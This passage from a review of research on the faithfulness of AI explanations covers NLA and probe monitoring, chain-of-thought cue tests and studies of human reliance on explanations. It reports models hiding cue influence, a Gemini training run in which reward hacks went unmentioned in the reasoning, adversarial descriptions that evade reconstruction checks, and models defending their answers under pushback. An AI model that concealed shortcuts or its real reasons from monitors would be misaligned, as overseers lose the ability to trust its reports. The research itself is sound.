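| Words in the NLA's description | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The probe did better, so the activation given to the verbalizer contained at least some of the information. On a different dataset, the descriptions scored 0.83 to 0.92. Sood attributes these scores to the dataset's repetitiveness, since it has only 32 distinct claims, but they could also mean that NLA descriptions sometimes do include the link.

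Sood also asked why the link is usually missing. When a sentence about whether the model had been swayed was added to the description, the reconstructor did no better if the sentence was true than if it was false. The loss therefore did not reward the verbalizer for including this information.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reaches a similar result with a different design. Two models answered some multiple-choice questions with a hint and again without it, which showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this influence in both models' activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. On this evidence, a regulator would be wrong to take the absence of a damaging description as exoneration, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns might happen.

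Sood also tested a language-model judge by planting the same unusual word in every description of a swayed trial and in no others, then asking the judge to pick the swayed trial from each pair. Noticing the word would have given a perfect score, and guessing would have given 50 per cent. The judge scored 43 per cent on one NLA and 70.5 per cent on the other. The result affects several studies in this area, because most of the confabulation figures also come from language-model judges. Their task, comparing a claim with a text, is probably easier, but few of the audits test their judges this way.

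### Probes that go out of date

Probes detected the influence and the hint better than the descriptions did, but a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and it can stop working when the model changes. In Dingeto's small models, the probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training.

The new version still contained the information, but in a different form. Dingeto recorded the activations of the old and new versions on about 7,000 shared inputs and fitted a linear map with a constant between them. This map restored the old probes' accuracy in all nine cases without any labeling. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Probes used to monitor a deployed model therefore need to be recalibrated after each update, which requires keeping the old version or its activations.

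NLAs seem to tolerate light fine-tuning better. Blasi Núñez and colleagues reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining the NLAs, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. This result doesn't establish that the descriptions stay true, and light fine-tuning changes a model less than the continued training in Dingeto's experiment.

### Training the model instead of its reader

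Dingeto first tried to repair the NLA. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims raised the reward but did not improve the result of an independent audit, because the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange sentences. Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions was worse, because it erased details that a probe could previously read.

The repair that worked, called RECAP, changes the target in another way. While the model trains, small linear predictors read its activations and try to recover content that the designer has chosen. Their error joins the ordinary language-modelling loss:

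$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\bigl(h(\theta),y\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's weights, $\phi$ are the predictors' weights, $y$ are the correct values of the chosen content, and $w$ is the importance of keeping that content readable. Training therefore rewards the model for storing the content where a simple reader can find it. Dingeto tests the result with new probes, in case the model and the original predictors have adapted to each other.

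In the artificial stories, new probes decoded the chosen content perfectly, and new NLAs described it correctly almost every time. The private codes disappeared, and the model's prediction error rose by a negligible 0.001 nats.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. The chosen content was whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. The NLA's claims about these words were true 44 to 46 per cent of the time, against 0 to 6 per cent without RECAP. Neither larger reconstructors nor direct rewards for truth closed the remaining gap. A probe did much better than the NLA, ranking the NLA's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on an ordinary model.

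Dingeto also tested the probe against deliberate deception by simulating an adversary who replaces a true word in the description with a false one, choosing the false word that lowers the reconstruction score least. The most successful replacements avoided about 87 per cent of the usual drop in the score, so they would have been hard to detect from the score alone. The probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.95, but it did no better than chance on the ordinary model.

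All of this holds only for content that someone chose in advance, and RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the list. It also has to be part of training. When Dingeto continued training without the predictors, most of the benefit was gone within 250 steps. A more serious obstacle is that the method needs correct values to train on. These are easy to obtain for whether a word is present, but nobody has a comparable list of the moments when a model intends to deceive.

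Even a perfect reading of an activation shows only what information the model stores, which the model may not use. When Dingeto altered the stored content in the activations, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a probe could correctly report information that the model was not using.

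## Experiments on whether stated reasoning matches what drove the answer

Written reasoning is easier to test than a description of an activation, because the experimenter controls what the model reads. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The experimenter asks again, adding a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model now answers C, the cue very probably caused the switch, and the experimenter can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

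Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of cue: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option before, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a hint about what the automatic grader expects, and an answer key obtained without permission. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young also reports that models that had learned to exploit such cues for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

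### What happened in 29,880 runs

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download), using 498 questions. Excluding the visual cue, which rarely worked, leaves 12 × 498 × 5 = 29,880 runs with a cue. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the cue.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all cued runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model switched to the cued option and acknowledged the cue | 7,161 | 24% |
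| Model switched to the cued option without acknowledging the cue | 3,115 | 10% |
| Model did not switch to the cued option | 19,604 | 66% |

The rate researchers usually report is 7,161 of the 10,276 switches, or 69.7 per cent. It excludes the other 19,604 runs, although a cue may have influenced some of those too, for example by making a model less sure of an answer it kept. So the rate doesn't measure how often reasoning is faithful in general.

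Comparing models by the share of switches they acknowledge can also mislead. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7 per cent of its switches and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3 per cent, but both switched without acknowledging the influence in roughly 14 per cent of runs (the switching rate multiplied by the share of switches left unacknowledged). The two results are similar because Qwen switched about twice as often, in 44.6 per cent of runs against 22.4 per cent for Seed.

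Acknowledgment also depended on the cue, ranging from 35.5 per cent when the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the option before to 79.4 per cent for the stolen answer key. Model size explained very little of the variation.

These figures depend heavily on the judge, however. Young also used a procedure that first searched the reasoning for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. For the professor cue, this procedure found acknowledgment in 97.3 per cent of switches, compared with 53.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor's belief, while Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model all contributed to the difference.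 It would be a mistake to quote any of these numbers as a model's honesty rate.

Many users see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93 per cent and 0 per cent. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a model that gives short answers will leave out most of its reasoning anyway.

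### Preferences found in emails

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, on a more realistic kind of cue. For instance, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can see signs of the user's politics. These signs appear in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, and as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

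This test is stricter than Young's because the model has to state in its reasoning that it decided to tailor the answer. All 15 models did so less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues also report the share of eligible cued answers in which a model followed the cue without stating this decision. That share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. The two OLMo models seldom stated a decision about tool cues, but they also seldom followed those cues, so they had few such answers.

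Some of the cases in which the reasoning doesn't mention tailoring may be coincidences, because each question has only two sides and an answer can match the user's side without any influence from the cue. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue, but they can't eliminate it. If models ignore tool results more often, a larger share of the matches there will be accidental, with no tailoring for the reasoning to mention. That could account for part of the gap.

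Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored their answers to user messages without saying so.

Gema and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning adds for someone who can already see the conversation and the answer. They had GPT-5.6-Luna score how much each answer was tailored to the user. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73 with the reasoning, at most 0.019 higher than without it.

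### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or *reward hack*, is a solution that scores well without doing the task properly, such as a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs.

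According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in a model's reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

The 61 per cent fall is in a count of words, not in the number of openly discussed hacks. If there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 would be silent and 89 openly discussed. If hacks then rose in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 openly discussed. On that rough calculation, openly discussed hacks fell by only about a tenth, and silent hacks quadrupled.

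The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant in that run. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one comparison.

The reasoning became less useful as an explanation because the absence of any mention of a hack became weaker evidence that a solution was honest. If half of all solutions were hacks and honest solutions never mentioned hacking, someone who saw no mention of a hack and concluded that the solution was honest would be wrong 10 per cent of the time at the start of training and 27 per cent at the end. The penalty discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts, whether or not it still took them.

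### Asking a model what would change its answer

People can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. Most such explanations are hard to check, but people can test a counterfactual ("I would have predicted low risk if the blood pressure were 110") by changing the input and asking again in a new conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models, using simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contained every possible combination of a few features, which came to between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. By collecting a model's prediction for every case, they could find the smallest change that would actually reverse its answer.

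When asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it changed far more than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest available value for every feature (four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet) in 46 per cent of cases. Only 2.9 per cent of the models' answers matched the smallest change that would have worked.

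Asking for the smallest change produced the opposite error. On the income data, the share of counterfactuals that reversed the prediction fell from 97 to 36 per cent. In the earlier loan example, the applicant earning 29,900 would be told either "approved at 200,000", which is true but nearly useless, or "approved at 29,950", which is false. Unstable predictions explain few of these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91.4 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

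These models are old by now, and larger ones may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from two families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, while the edits stayed fairly small. But replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review would change almost any competent model's classification. A model may therefore succeed because it understands reviews, even if it knows little about itself. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, whose task was harder to solve this way, found no clear relationship between success and general ability.

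Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. This prompt made the edits smaller and the explanations more plausible, as the edits overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important. It also made the explanations less faithful, because the edits reversed the model's answer less often.

### Explanations that help predict a model

A better result for self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer, another language model, sees a question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the answer to the second one with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

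$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If an observer goes from 70 to 79 per cent correct, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The result held when the observers read the written reasoning instead of the explanation for the user. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, which suggests that self-explanations contain some information that other models don't have.

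*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also finds that explanations help on average, though the size of the benefit depends on how the experimenter constructs the second question. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation still led all five observers to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

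### Incomplete reasoning and false reasoning

GPT-5.2's stated principle was a false account of its choices. A text that fails a cue test may only have left something out, which is a milder fault. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused omission with falsehood. A model's computation is spread over many parts of a network, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts were unfaithful by the cue test. They then applied other tests to those texts, including one that replaced the whole text with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one, so the model had been using what it wrote.

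They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the professor cue, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that a single sample of reasoning is incomplete. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a model that mentions the cue in only 13 per cent of attempts would reach about the same figure, and a user normally sees one attempt. For cues in the metadata or in visual marks, more attempts made little difference.

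Their strongest evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a cue's effect on the answer passes through the written text. Some of the effect did pass through it, even when the text never mentioned the cue. A model might read the professor's opinion, write a one-sided argument for C, and then choose C because of that argument. The text drives the answer in this case, but it still misleads a reader who wants to know why the model favoured C. Under the definition used here, the omission is a misleading-explanation failure.

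Other explanations are plainly false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make an error in a written step and still reach the right answer without mentioning a correction, so the written steps can't be all that produced the answer. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful reasoning, gives an example in which seven versions of a model were asked for the next number in a sequence and all abandoned the correct answer, 1, for the hinted 0. The version trained with the new method wrote that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer". This is bad mathematics but a faithful explanation, whereas models trained in other ways often invented a justification for the hinted answer. A cue test scores an invented justification the same as a sound but incomplete argument.

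### Problems too hard to solve without writing

Written reasoning should be most informative when the model can't manage without it. A model can add 5 and 3 in a single pass through the network, so it may write down the sum and never use it. In a long calculation, it needs the intermediate results written down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by altering a step. In the original text, a woman with five apples buys three more and has 8. In the altered text, she buys seven more and has 12. If the model continues with 12, it was using the text, and if it continues with 8, it was ignoring it. The model may also notice the change and correct it. The paper's title indicates that the role of the text depends on the difficulty of the task.

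Research reviewed in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) suggests that written steps influence the answer more when a problem needs more computation and when the model was trained specifically to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings, along with evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

This also suggests why cue experiments give such poor results. A cue gives the model an answer, so the model doesn't have to work one out, and little depends on whether its written reasoning is accurate. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about reasoning on a hard proof or a long programming task, where a false step would usually make the result wrong.

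The reply is much less reassuring about influences that a model can act on without writing out its reasoning. A language model that assesses loans may need to write out its arithmetic to get the repayments right, so a reader can put some trust in those lines. But the applicant's gender can sway the model's decision without any written steps.

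## Experiments with people who rely on explanations

A loan officer who sees a biased decision with correct arithmetic below it may approve or question the decision, and testing the model alone cannot show which. To find out, researchers give people AI advice on cases with known answers and count how often they decide correctly. Such experiments are rare compared with tests on models.

In most of these experiments, people decide alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with both the answer and an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a typical example in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also had a heatmap. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the further gain with the heatmap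 was not statistically significant.

An average like this can hide what people do when the advice is wrong. *Over-reliance* means following wrong AI advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. Suppose an AI gives correct advice for 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, doctors follow 85 per cent of the correct advice and correct half of the errors, so they get 68 + 10 = 78 patients right. With explanations, they follow 95 per cent of the correct advice but correct only 20 per cent of the errors, so they get 76 + 4 = 80 right. Accuracy improves slightly, but the doctors correct 4 of the AI's errors instead of 10.

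If the patients change and the AI is right about only 60 in 100, people with the same habits make 71 correct decisions without explanations and 65 with them. A study therefore needs to report both how often people follow correct advice and their *recovery*, the share of the AI's errors that they fix.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that AI advice raised dermatologists' accuracy from 63 to 65 per cent. Their accuracy rose by 3 per cent when the advice was right and fell by 7 per cent when it was wrong.

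*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares how people respond to advice with and without explanations. Explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper counts these results as an improvement in appropriate reliance, but it warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, since they may simply have made people agree more.

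Some studies can't detect over-reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped, but the advice was always correct, so participants had no wrong advice to follow.

### A fluent explanation or a stated probability

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. Two used RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver chooses the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options.

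In the first experiment, 27 students answered up to 16 puzzles three times each: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was a heatmap or a short text. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after students saw the answer, and was 48.8 per cent after they saw the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. The explanations made the students more confident without making them more accurate, though the sample was small.

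In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups solved ten puzzles each. One group had no AI, and the other four saw answers of which six were right and four wrong. These are the results for two of the groups:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |

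Each group had 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers. The students who read the text recovered 13 times out of 80, compared with 30 out of 80 for those who saw probabilities. However, recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI help (p = .055). If the form of support made no difference, variation this large would still occur in about one in 18 experiments. In their August 2026 revision, Cohen and colleagues reported the result as not significant and dropped their earlier claim of a "Persuasion Paradox".

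Dropping the claim was also right because the two groups saw different AIs and different puzzles. The text came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on RAVEN puzzles. Cohen and colleagues chose each group's puzzles separately so that its AI would get four wrong. DCNet's errors may have been easier to spot. Overall accuracy was also close, at 60.5 per cent with probabilities and 57 per cent with text (calculated from the table).

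Showing an AI's uncertainty can also lead to errors. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a 2025 trial, pharmacists checked filled prescriptions. Those whose AI displayed its uncertainty were more likely to reject a correct medication that the AI had advised them to accept, even compared with pharmacists working alone. The trial also found that pharmacists relied too much on an AI that gave only its verdict.

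### False explanations, wrong answers and misreadings

An explanation can make a decision worse for three reasons. It may misdescribe how the model reached its answer. It may accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer, and so make the error look reasonable. Or the reader may misunderstand an accurate explanation. Higher fidelity to the model would prevent only the first problem.

In *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues tested misleading explanations on 22 master's students, who solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot. The chatbot's answer was correct in 13 puzzles, and six of those answers came with a misleading explanation. In one puzzle, "flowers" was the odd word out because all the other words were names of flowers, but the explanation called them colours.

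The students did much worse on these six puzzles than on the seven with a correct answer and a good explanation. The harm was under-reliance, since they would have done better to accept the chatbot's answer. Their confidence did not differ significantly between the two sets, which Cabitza and colleagues interpret as a sign that the students failed to notice the bad explanations. Some students may instead have noticed them and distrusted the answer as a result. The two conditions also used different puzzles, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

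The chatbot was a mock-up with prepared replies, so its explanations were false about the puzzles, not about a model. Testing whether an explanation's fidelity to the model matters to readers requires a model whose reasons are known. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated one. They made charts by adding a short peak or valley to a random line, and the simulated classifier sorted the charts by which had been added. The random line had peaks and valleys of its own, so people needed a heatmap to find the added one. Each of four groups saw heatmaps whose highlighted area overlapped it to a different extent.

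| Overlap with the part that mattered | Accuracy in predicting the classifier |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the 50 people in the group with 70 per cent overlap learned very little from their heatmaps. The difference between 85 and 100 per cent overlap was inconclusive. This is good evidence that false explanations do harm, and that some differences in fidelity may be too small to matter to readers.

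Only 14 of the 51 people who saw the fully correct heatmaps could name the right pattern afterwards, while 31 named something else, such as a general trend. They had completed 20 practice rounds with feedback, which few loan applicants will get. Some people predicted the classifier's decisions well and still described its rule wrongly. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so asking users whether they understand an explanation would be a poor way to find bad explanations.

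*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) gives an example of a true explanation that made a wrong answer convincing. A classifier that works by comparing photographs with similar training images mislabelled a tow truck as a cab. All six people who saw only this label rejected it, but three of another six who also saw the matching images accepted it. The images were relevant to how the classifier reached its answer, so a more faithful explanation would not have helped. With twelve people and one hand-picked photograph, the example can only illustrate the problem, and the paper's main result is that such explanations improve accuracy overall.

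### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help doctors notice a bad model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from real case descriptions. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) notes that the clinicians worked in 13 US states and that the researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's predictions with or without explanations.

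The clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73 per cent. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heatmaps showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The researchers also trained models to be biased, for instance to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover, even though the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

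The researchers had built the bias in, so they knew the heatmaps pointed to a real fault in the model. False explanations therefore can't be why the clinicians' accuracy didn't recover. The clinicians may have ignored the heatmaps, or looked at them without realising that low bone density meant the model was responding to age. Accuracy scores can't show which happened. Either way, this is not a misleading-explanation failure as defined earlier, because the heatmaps contained the information the clinicians needed.

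To separate all three causes, an experiment would need a model whose reasons are known, advice that is sometimes wrong, and explanations that are sometimes false. Baer and colleagues varied whether the explanations were true and could measure misreading, but their participants never had to judge whether the classifier was right. Jabbour and colleagues varied the quality of the advice but did not add false heatmaps.

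*Can You Explain That?* (2019) studied combinations of correct and incorrect answers and explanations in a game where people find an image with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations hurt performance. Correct explanations alone did not improve it, although a few of them helped when most of the AI's answers were wrong. Cohen and colleagues can't separate the causes in their experiments, because nobody knows whether Claude's text describes how Claude solved the puzzle.

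### Other professionals in 2025 and 2026

Studies of professionals more often find that explanations change what people look at or accept than that they improve decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the AI's advice. But participants accepted about as much advice with explanations as without. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide on, so the explanation was replacing their own check of the plan.

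A larger experiment used real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve. According to Harvard Business School, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw both the recommendation and the reasons for it. In the latest analysis, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding reasons made people follow the advice more, and challenge it less when it was wrong, without improving the outcome.

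Asking for more explanation does not necessarily help either. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check GPT-4's answers by questioning it. The harder they pushed back, the more strongly its replies supported the original answers.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, finds that whether the AI was correct affected clinicians more consistently than whether it gave explanations. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

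### When explanations helped

The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues gave a very different result from the other two. Eighty students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the AI was again right on six of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5 per cent of the time. Those who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5 reached 72.5 per cent, above the AI's own 60 per cent. They followed the AI's correct answers more often (89.2 against 62.5 per cent) and more often answered correctly when the AI was wrong (47.5 against 27.5 per cent).

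One plausible reason is that the explanation had a sentence or two on every answer option, so students could check each one against the question. The RAVEN explanations were a few lines of text in favour of one option, which students had to translate back into a visual pattern. But the task, the AI model and the format all changed, so Cohen and colleagues can't say which change made the difference. Even here, the students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

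Earlier work also suggests that it matters whether explanations cover alternative answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues found that explaining only the AI's top answer made people do worse on both LSAT questions and beer reviews when that answer was wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the idea on people who could not easily check the answers. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people.

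| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support the second claim. Written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Overall accuracy was 60.4 per cent both in that group and in the group shown two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments do look better if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because they reduced acceptance of wrong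 answers from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent. However, that difference is only about seven judgments in a hundred, so it needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

The one-sided argument was the only explanation that made people more likely to accept wrong answers. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) describes how language models make such arguments convincing, for instance by reframing the question or selecting details that favour the wrong answer. People found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for R1's own reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument afterwards, so it seemed plausible without having any basis for being faithful to R1's reasoning.

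Two-sided support also did well on a more practical task, reporting illegal online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested *evaluative AI*, which presents evidence for and against the possible decisions instead of defending one. People made more accurate decisions and handled the AI's errors better than with conventional explanations. But they took longer (a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204) and did not write better reasons in their reports.

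*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports the clearest gain among doctors. Their accuracy, averaged over cases with and without melanoma, rose from 79.9 per cent with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7 per cent with explanations added. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. As the title indicates, the explanations resembled a dermatologist's own, so the participants were well equipped to compare them with the lesion.

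In most of these successes, the reader could check the explanation against the case, or at least see the arguments for another answer. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that few do. Later evidence mostly supports this, although Palod's participants benefited somewhat from reasoning about problems that most of them could not solve.

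Feedback may help people learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments to find when people working with an AI outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. They tended to when people received both explanations and feedback on their decisions, but tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when people received explanations without feedback. The studies also differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. The pattern is still worrying for deployed systems, since a bank may not learn for years whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

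Even a checkable explanation doesn't help people who don't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often spent very little time on explanations, especially when the AI agreed with them. A misleading suggestion easily led participants who knew little about AI to abandon a correct first choice.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. They could choose to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to look, most often when their bonus depended on the loans being repaid.

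## Evidence from systems in use

Experiments with volunteers can show how people react to false explanations, but not how often companies give them, because the researchers choose the explanations. To find that out, someone has to check what working systems tell their users. Outsiders can do this most easily on social media, where anyone with an account can see the explanations.

### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

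TikTok tells users why it recommended some of the videos in their feed. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou collected many of these explanations using *sockpuppets*, automated accounts that imitate users (*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, 2024). Some accounts liked videos, shared them or followed their creators, while others did none of this (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025).

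TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment.

The researchers in this audit could check the explanation against a known answer because it described the user's past. They controlled the account and knew that it had posted no comments, so they could show that the explanation was false without access to TikTok's recommender. Most explanations describe the model instead. A loan applicant can't check a SHAP score for income against her payslips, because the score is about what the bank's model would do with other incomes.

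The check can only refute an explanation. If the account had posted comments, "You commented on similar videos" might have been true, but the comments might still not have influenced the recommendation. So at least 34 per cent of that account's videos came with a false reason, and the audit can't establish how many of the other reasons were the real ones.

Mousavi and colleagues found that TikTok's explanations for its recommendations always included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". That is presumably also true of many videos that TikTok did not recommend to the account, so even if true, it does not explain why TikTok recommended that particular video.

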